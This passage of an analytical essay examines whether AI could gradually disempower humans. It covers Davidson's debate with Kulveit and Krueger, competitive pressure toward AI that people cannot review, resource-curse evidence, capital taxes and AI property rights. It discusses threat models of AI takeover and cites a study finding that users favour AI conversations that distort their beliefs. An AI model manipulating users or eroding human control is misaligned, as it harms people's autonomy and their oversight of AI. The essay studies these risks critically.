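In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. Suppose a family earns $40,000 and spends half of it on food, housing and energy. If its income doubles to $80,000 but AI systems bid up the prices of those necessities fivefold, they now cost $100,000 and the family can no longer afford them, though entertainment might be almost free. Necessities could also run short because firms stop maintaining supply chains that serve mainly people.

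Relative disempowerment could make absolute disempowerment harder to prevent. A population that controls 3% of spending has little power to stop the other 97% from raising the price of land.

### Davidson's objection

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson is not convinced that a gradual loss of human influence is a separate danger. He thinks every persuasive version of the argument depends on either misaligned AI or a few people ending up with most of the power.

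He starts with the people who would lose influence last, such as heads of government and owners of AI companies. If their AI were aligned, it would warn them that they were about to lose control. They would have strong reasons to prevent this, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. Everyone else might still lose influence to this group. He guesses that a future in which all people lose power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also expects people's investments to preserve much of their economic influence.

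Davidson adds that handing decisions to aligned AI might be good. He says people are often selfish and incompetent, and compares leaving them in charge of important decisions to letting a ten-year-old make them. If the grocery chain's AI wasted less food and stocked more of what customers would choose after careful thought, they could get more of what they wanted even though nobody reviewed the AI's orders.

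He also sees less need to act in advance, because the process would be gradual and people could watch it develop and respond with the help of better AI.

### What Kulveit and Krueger replied

Jan Kulveit's first response to Davidson is that whether aligned AI would prevent gradual disempowerment depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks disempowerment could still happen if the word means that AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts without doing anything terrible. He agrees that it couldn't happen if aligned AI did what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, but that is a much higher standard.

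He then asks whom the AI would be aligned to. He expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, leaving its officials to approve whatever it proposes. If it served the president personally instead, a republic would turn into a dictatorship. Similarly, an AI that faithfully pursues the grocery chain's profit targets isn't necessarily doing what any manager, owner or customer wants.

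Kulveit also doubts that people with formal power would keep real power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how much they collect or how the government spends it. A commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Parliament's supporters beheaded one and overthrew another. This weakens the comparison as an example of gradual loss, but it still shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice the change and adjust the AI's goals.

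David Krueger, another co-author of the paper, gave a reason leaders might notice people losing influence and still not stop it. A leader might accept being rich and powerful for a century in return for letting AI take over afterwards. Leaders who refused such deals could fall behind those who accepted, so even far-sighted ones would feel pressure to accept. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the gains, and there is no obviously correct way to do that.

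Davidson answered that this story seems to involve misalignment, because otherwise the leader could hand over control to AI that represented his interests. Krueger disagreed, but said he mainly worried that safe AI may perform so much worse than unsafe AI that competition prevents anyone from using it. Suppose the grocery chain could buy an AI system whose decisions people could fully review, but which saved only 50 cents per $100 of sales instead of $2. After matching its rival's prices, the chain would make $1.50 per $100 of sales with the safer system and $3 with the other.

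This reply is the most convincing because it doesn't require anyone to be deceived or foolish. If it is right, Davidson's point partly stands, because the AI that firms end up using would be misaligned. But even if researchers solved alignment in the laboratory, people could still lose influence unless governments or agreements between firms made the safer systems worth using.

Davidson's original post also gave the strongest version of the argument he could construct, which he found more persuasive than he had expected. In that version, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and people come to prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for that preference. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values.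 Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, mostly about personal matters. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average.

The two sides now agree that AI could erode human influence without seeking power, and that ordinary people could lose influence to a small elite. They still disagree about whether that elite would lose control too, and about how strong competition would be compared with the elite's desire to stay in charge. Davidson says the paper is too abstract to settle these questions, and he has a point. The grocery chain's choice depends on whether human review costs it ten cents or two dollars, and the paper doesn't estimate that cost for any industry.

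### Delegating a task or giving up authority

In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies had a similar argument in public. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should give superintelligent AI some decision-making power. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI also said people should have control over the future.

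Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said Axios had confused letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Axios stood by its reporting. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills quotes Amodei's complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

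Amodei's distinction is useful, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a better way to draw it than by the size of a decision. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. They become permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

A driverless taxi passes this test because the passenger chooses the destination and California could order Waymo's cars off its freeways. One possible future in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to classify. Mills describes it as an economy in which AI systems decide what to reward in people and distribute resources accordingly, perhaps using principles derived from human values. Voters would be delegating a very large task if they could change those principles, but would have given up authority over their incomes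 if they couldn't.

The grocery chain is a difficult case for Amodei's distinction. Setting the price of milk is clearly a task, and the board never votes to give up its authority. But if every chain reached the third stage and none could switch its AI off without running out of food, AI would in effect set food prices for the whole country.

The companies that oppose handing control to AI face the same competitive pressure. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" and observes that organisations tend to give more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goal. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told a Harvard audience that many in the industry expect AI to take increasing control of companies and governing bodies because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive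 Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

A retailer could find out how much authority it still has by running one store without its AI for a week. If the staff could keep the shelves full, the board would still have a real choice about whether to use the AI. Repeating the test every year would also help buyers keep some of their skills, but it would cost money that a rival that skipped the test could spend on lower prices.

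## Could ownership, taxes and votes preserve human influence without human labour?

People who didn't work could still have an income and some power if they owned shares in AI companies, received money from the government or voted on how to use the wealth AI produces. But this depends on courts recognising their shares and officials acting on their votes. Today, a government that ignored people's property or voting rights would risk strikes, lost taxes and soldiers who refused orders. If AI did all the work of employees and soldiers, people would depend much more on institutions they had set up earlier, and on whoever controlled the machines that enforced the law.

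### Who owns the capital?

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become increasingly concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In the past, machines needed workers, so when the rich bought more machines, each one earned less and wages rose. Trammell and Patel expect this limit on inequality to disappear once robots can operate the machines too, and nearly all income to go to owners.

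Stock ownership in the United States is very unequal. In 2023, the richest 1% of households owned 54% of the publicly traded stock that households held, the next 9% owned 39%, and the poorer half owned 1%. If 100 households shared $10 million of dividends in these proportions, the richest would receive $5.4 million and the poorest 50 would receive $2,000 each.

Many people's main asset is their house, and Trammell and Patel expect houses to gain little value from automation. A cheap house in Kansas City, for example, doesn't help anyone build robots, and the very rich won't want to live in it.

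The gap could widen if large investors earn higher returns than small ones. Private companies, which are mostly open only to large investors, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. When Trammell and Patel wrote, the Sultan of Oman could invest directly in Elon Musk's company xAI, but an American couldn't do so through a workplace pension. If large investors earned 20% a year and small ones 15%, a large fortune would grow about 3.6 times as much as a small one over 30 years.

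Davidson expects people to keep up by having AI invest for them, which he thinks would fail only if the AI were badly misaligned. One critic replied that good advice is little use to people who are legally barred from the best investments. Another commenter pointed out that the same rules would exclude most AI systems. Davidson concluded that the restrictions would concentrate wealth among those allowed to make these investments, at the expense of both other people and AI.

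### The comparison with aristocrats

In his blog essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge argues that people would lose most of their economic power even if they started out owning all the capital. He compares them to the landed aristocrats who dominated Europe before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats had political power and enough wealth to invest in factories and railways, yet they became minor players within 100 to 200 years.

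He thinks this happened partly because the most valuable kind of capital changed. Landowners understood farmland but couldn't judge what a factory would earn. They also couldn't buy a share of every promising business, and many of the best ones grew by reinvesting their profits. Index funds have a similar weakness today, because they mostly hold companies that are already large.

A simple formula shows how the original owners' share could shrink:

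s = ((1 + c)/2)^n

Here s is the share of all capital that the original owners still hold after the economy has doubled n times, and c is the fraction of their returns that they keep and reinvest. The rest goes to newcomers, who reinvest everything they earn. If c is 0.5, the original owners will be about 58 times richer after ten doublings but own less than 6% of all capital. If c is 0.99, they will still own 95%. Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of new value today.

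Some commenters on the essay objected that many aristocrats' descendants are still rich. Others replied that this leaves out the families who lost everything to revolution, conquest or land reform.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were people and could own factories. AI systems can't own property under current law, so the value that today's owners fail to capture would go mainly to other people, such as company founders. The comparison is therefore better evidence that today's owners will lose ground to newcomers than that humanity will lose ground to AI.

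Kulveit gives an example of how people could lose ownership in practice without any change in the law. A rich philanthropist sets up a foundation to advance science and puts AI in charge, because human trustees might be less faithful to its mission. The foundation keeps its discoveries and reinvests its income. The AI is doing what the philanthropist asked, but no living person receives the money or decides how to use it. If many foundations like this grew faster than human fortunes, people could end up with almost none of the world's capital.

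### What if the state stops protecting property?

Kulveit thinks relying on investments would make people more dependent on the state. Davidson asked why, since property already depends completely on the state. Kulveit's side answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If nobody could earn a wage, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

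Some critics doubt that property rights would survive. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital* collects several of their replies to Trammell and Patel. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says superintelligent AI would care about human property law no more than the sea would care about a claim written in crayon. The technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it odd to imagine that AI with such fantastic abilities would still obey the property laws of 2025.

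### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments look after people because people pay taxes and can threaten a government's hold on power. Suppose it costs a state $100,000 to train a nurse who will later pay $300,000 in tax. The state gains $200,000 by training her. If AI does all the nursing, training her still costs $100,000 but brings in no tax.

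Drago and Laine compare income from AI with income from oil. Many countries rich in natural resources have had bad governments, a pattern known as the "resource curse". A government that gets its money from oil has less reason to build schools, and they expect a government that gets its money from AI companies to have even less. Oil runs out, and governments that sell it still need human soldiers and officials, but AI could replace those people too.

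They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to supply a share as large as oil does in those two countries, the curse might be taking hold.

But oil income alone doesn't determine how a government treats people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Oman expanded public services, and deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the wealth, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

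The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, think autocrats share oil wealth when they fear a revolt. This makes Oman a less hopeful example, because AI might make revolts much easier to prevent. Drago and Laine expect cheap surveillance and autonomous drones to have this effect, and they warn that a ruler who shares wealth under pressure can stop once the pressure is gone.

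### What happened in oil states

Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed hundreds of studies and found strong evidence that oil helps autocracies survive. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic between 1960 and the time of his review. Some studies of existing democracies find that oil makes them more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it harms the poorer ones.

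Critics question whether oil is the cause. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argue that other lasting differences between countries could explain both their reliance on oil and their lack of democracy. Using data going back to 1800, they compared each country with its own past and found no resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the curse appeared around 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments seized the companies' assets or demanded better contracts. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it.

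This answers much of Haber and Menaldo's criticism, because lasting differences between countries can't easily explain an effect that appeared so suddenly. Politics may also affect oil production, but Ross notes that companies invest less in unstable and undemocratic countries, which should make the curse look weaker than it is. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* examines what happens as oil runs out and finds the effect stated in its title.

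Oil seems to have become most useful to autocrats when governments took control of the profits. This complicates proposals for governments to collect AI's profits and share them with citizens, as a democracy might, because an autocrat could use the same fund to pay his police.

Norway is the usual example of escaping the resource curse. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the state's oil income, is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, according to Drago and Laine. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011), in *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway*, explain that the country already had a stable democracy and an efficient civil service when it began producing oil in the 1970s. It also had a labour movement that wanted a political system in which most people would benefit from natural resources.

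Norway shows that a democracy can share a large income that comes mostly from something other than work. But Norwegians kept working, and the share of adults in the labour force rose from about 65% in 1970 to 80% in 2006 as many more women took jobs. The government has never had to share wealth with people whose work it didn't need.

### Taxing capital

Once AI has made people rich enough, supporting everyone could be cheap. If the economy were 100 times its present size, a 1% tax on output would raise as much as the whole economy produces today. But Mowshowitz points out that these payments would be charity if the people receiving them had no leverage.

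Trammell and Patel want to limit inequality as well as poverty, and conclude that this would require a high, progressive global tax on capital. Without global agreement, investors could move their money to countries with lower taxes. If capital earns 5% a year and investors put all their profits into the low-tax country, that country will have twice as much capital as the high-tax country after about a decade. At 100% a year, this would take a year at most. The low-tax country might then become powerful enough to ignore sanctions.

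Taxing land avoids this problem because nobody can move it abroad. But land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, so even a 100% tax on that income would do little to reduce inequality.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that while firms still need workers, taxing capital could hurt them by discouraging investment, which would leave them with less equipment and lower pay. He thinks Trammell and Patel skip over a long period in which capital might receive 60% or 70% of income but people would still do useful work. Labour's share would fall to zero only if machines could replace people perfectly in every task, or if capital stayed profitable enough to keep growing faster than labour forever. Rapid progress could prevent such growth by making expensive machines obsolete within a year or two.

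A capital tax harms wages least once firms no longer need workers, but by then workers have lost the power to demand it. A government could pass the tax early at a low rate and have it rise automatically as labour's share of income falls, though a later government could still repeal it.

### Why did rulers share power?

Whether people can keep their votes without working depends partly on why they got them. Trammell and Patel discuss a theory, associated with the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, that industrialisation gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise, so elites had to share political power with them. In a similar theory, rulers gave ordinary men the vote because they needed them as soldiers. If these theories are right, AI that replaces workers and soldiers will remove rulers' reason to share power.

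Another explanation is that people may demand a say in government because they pay for it through taxes. Ross describes a small-scale test of this idea, an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia. Villagers monitored officials more closely when they were led to think about taxes, but not when they were led to think about a windfall. On this explanation too, people could lose influence if AI companies come to pay most of the taxes.

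Democracy may also spread when elites have less to fear from it. The political scientist Thad Dunning argues that oil helped democracy in Latin America because governments could fund themselves with oil money, so the rich were less worried that poor voters would take their property. AI could have the same effect if a small tax on enormous wealth were enough to satisfy voters.

The reasons a country became democratic may also differ from the reasons it stays democratic. Francesco Caselli and Andrea Tesei, whose research Blattman describes, found that resource windfalls had no effect on the political systems of democracies but made some autocracies harsher. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll found that a huge oil discovery had not transformed politics in Guyana, a fragile democracy, in the way the resource curse predicts. An established democracy can therefore survive a large income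 that doesn't depend on its people's work.

However, all of these democracies still relied on people to run them. If a president lost an election and refused to leave, she would need soldiers and civil servants to obey her, and many might refuse, though an army of robots might not. Kulveit warns that AI could take over the work of soldiers, police and officials at roughly the same time as other work, so people would lose several kinds of influence at once.

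Trammell and Patel answer that people who aren't needed for production could still have power if they were able to cause enough destruction. AI might let many more people do serious damage, for example with biological weapons. Trammell and Patel hope societies can find a safer way to spread this kind of power, so that people have enough to get a say in the law but not enough to destroy the world.

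Kulveit doubts that people could use the threat of biological weapons to make a state share its wealth. He argues that these weapons kill people but don't damage data centres, so they would threaten a state less as machines took over its work. If they did threaten the state, it would have a reason to restrict people's freedom or to want fewer people. His reply is strong because a government frightened enough to share wealth may also be frightened enough to disarm the people threatening it.

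### Living under the same law as AI

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should care more about sharing laws with AI than about giving it human values. AI systems would need property and contracts to deal peacefully with one another. They might therefore hesitate to rob people, because that could weaken the laws protecting their own property. A similar concern helps protect pensioners today. Younger people could take their savings, but would then have reason to worry about their own.

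Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue that without these rights, people and AI systems with conflicting goals would each have reason to attack first, since neither could rely on the other's promises. Contracts would let them start with small trades, which would give both sides something to lose from a conflict.

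As in Mohseni's model, trade protects people only while AI needs what they offer. Hanson's argument is more relevant to a world without human labour because it doesn't depend on people being productive, but it holds only if AI systems believe that robbing people would endanger the AI systems' own property.

Mowshowitz doubts that they would believe this. He notes that groups with wealth but little power have often lost their property while everyone else's stayed safe. AI systems could likewise agree to take people's property while respecting one another's. He also expects that AI allowed to own property would end up with all the capital, even if it never broke the law, because it would invest better than people. Giving AI property rights would therefore remove the main weakness in Millidge's comparison with the aristocrats.

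### Can economists take institutions for granted?

More broadly, Kulveit complains that economists work out who would own what after AI transforms the world, but assume that courts, markets and states will keep working much as they do now. He thinks there is about a 1% chance that the assumptions in *Capital in the 22nd Century* will hold.

One answer is that an economist can state this assumption once and then study what follows. Trammell and Patel say they only want to explore the consequences of Piketty's model in an automated world, and they warn against assuming that democracy will survive by default. Albrecht, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says he has no good intuition for the distant future and thinks it reasonable to build from the basics.

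This is a fair defence of the calculations, and they are useful even if Kulveit is right. If inequality would become extreme even with courts and elections working well, those institutions alone aren't enough to prevent it. But the calculations can't show how safe people's shares would be, because the model assumes they are safe. Mohseni's bargaining model instead focuses on what people could still obtain if agreements broke down.

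### Income and control

Suppose a government wants every citizen to receive $10,000 a year from AI companies. It could tax the companies and send out payments, buy shares for a public fund, or give shares directly to citizens. The income would be the same at first, but how much control people had would depend on which option the government chose.

| | Who votes the shares? | What could end a citizen's income? |
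|---|---|---|
| Tax and payments | Private owners | A change in the budget |
| Public fund | Officials who answer to voters | A change in the fund's rules |
| Shares for every citizen | Citizens, or fund managers acting for them | Seizure of the shares, or the citizen's decision to sell them |

Payments could keep people comfortable, but they leave all decisions about production, including what AI companies build, with private owners. Trammell and Patel note that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally, would do little economic damage but would still let ownership of capital become completely concentrated.

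A public fund would give voters some say, but only through the government. If elections became a formality, officials would control both the companies and everyone's income. The government could gain the same power over its citizens that many autocrats gained from oil.

Giving shares to citizens would spread control more widely, and a government would have to take property from millions of people to get it back. But each citizen would have a tiny vote, and most would probably let a fund manager or an AI system use it for them. Many would sell their shares. If 5% of the remaining shareholders sold all their shares each year and never bought more, about 36% of citizens would still own any after 20 years. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how quickly people can spend their capital, since nobody could earn it back by working.

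A ban on selling shares would keep ownership widespread, but a government strong enough to enforce the ban might also be strong enough to seize the shares. Countries could reduce this risk by handing out shares while they still rely on human judges, soldiers and officials. Because these people would own shares too, they would have a personal reason to refuse an order to seize them.
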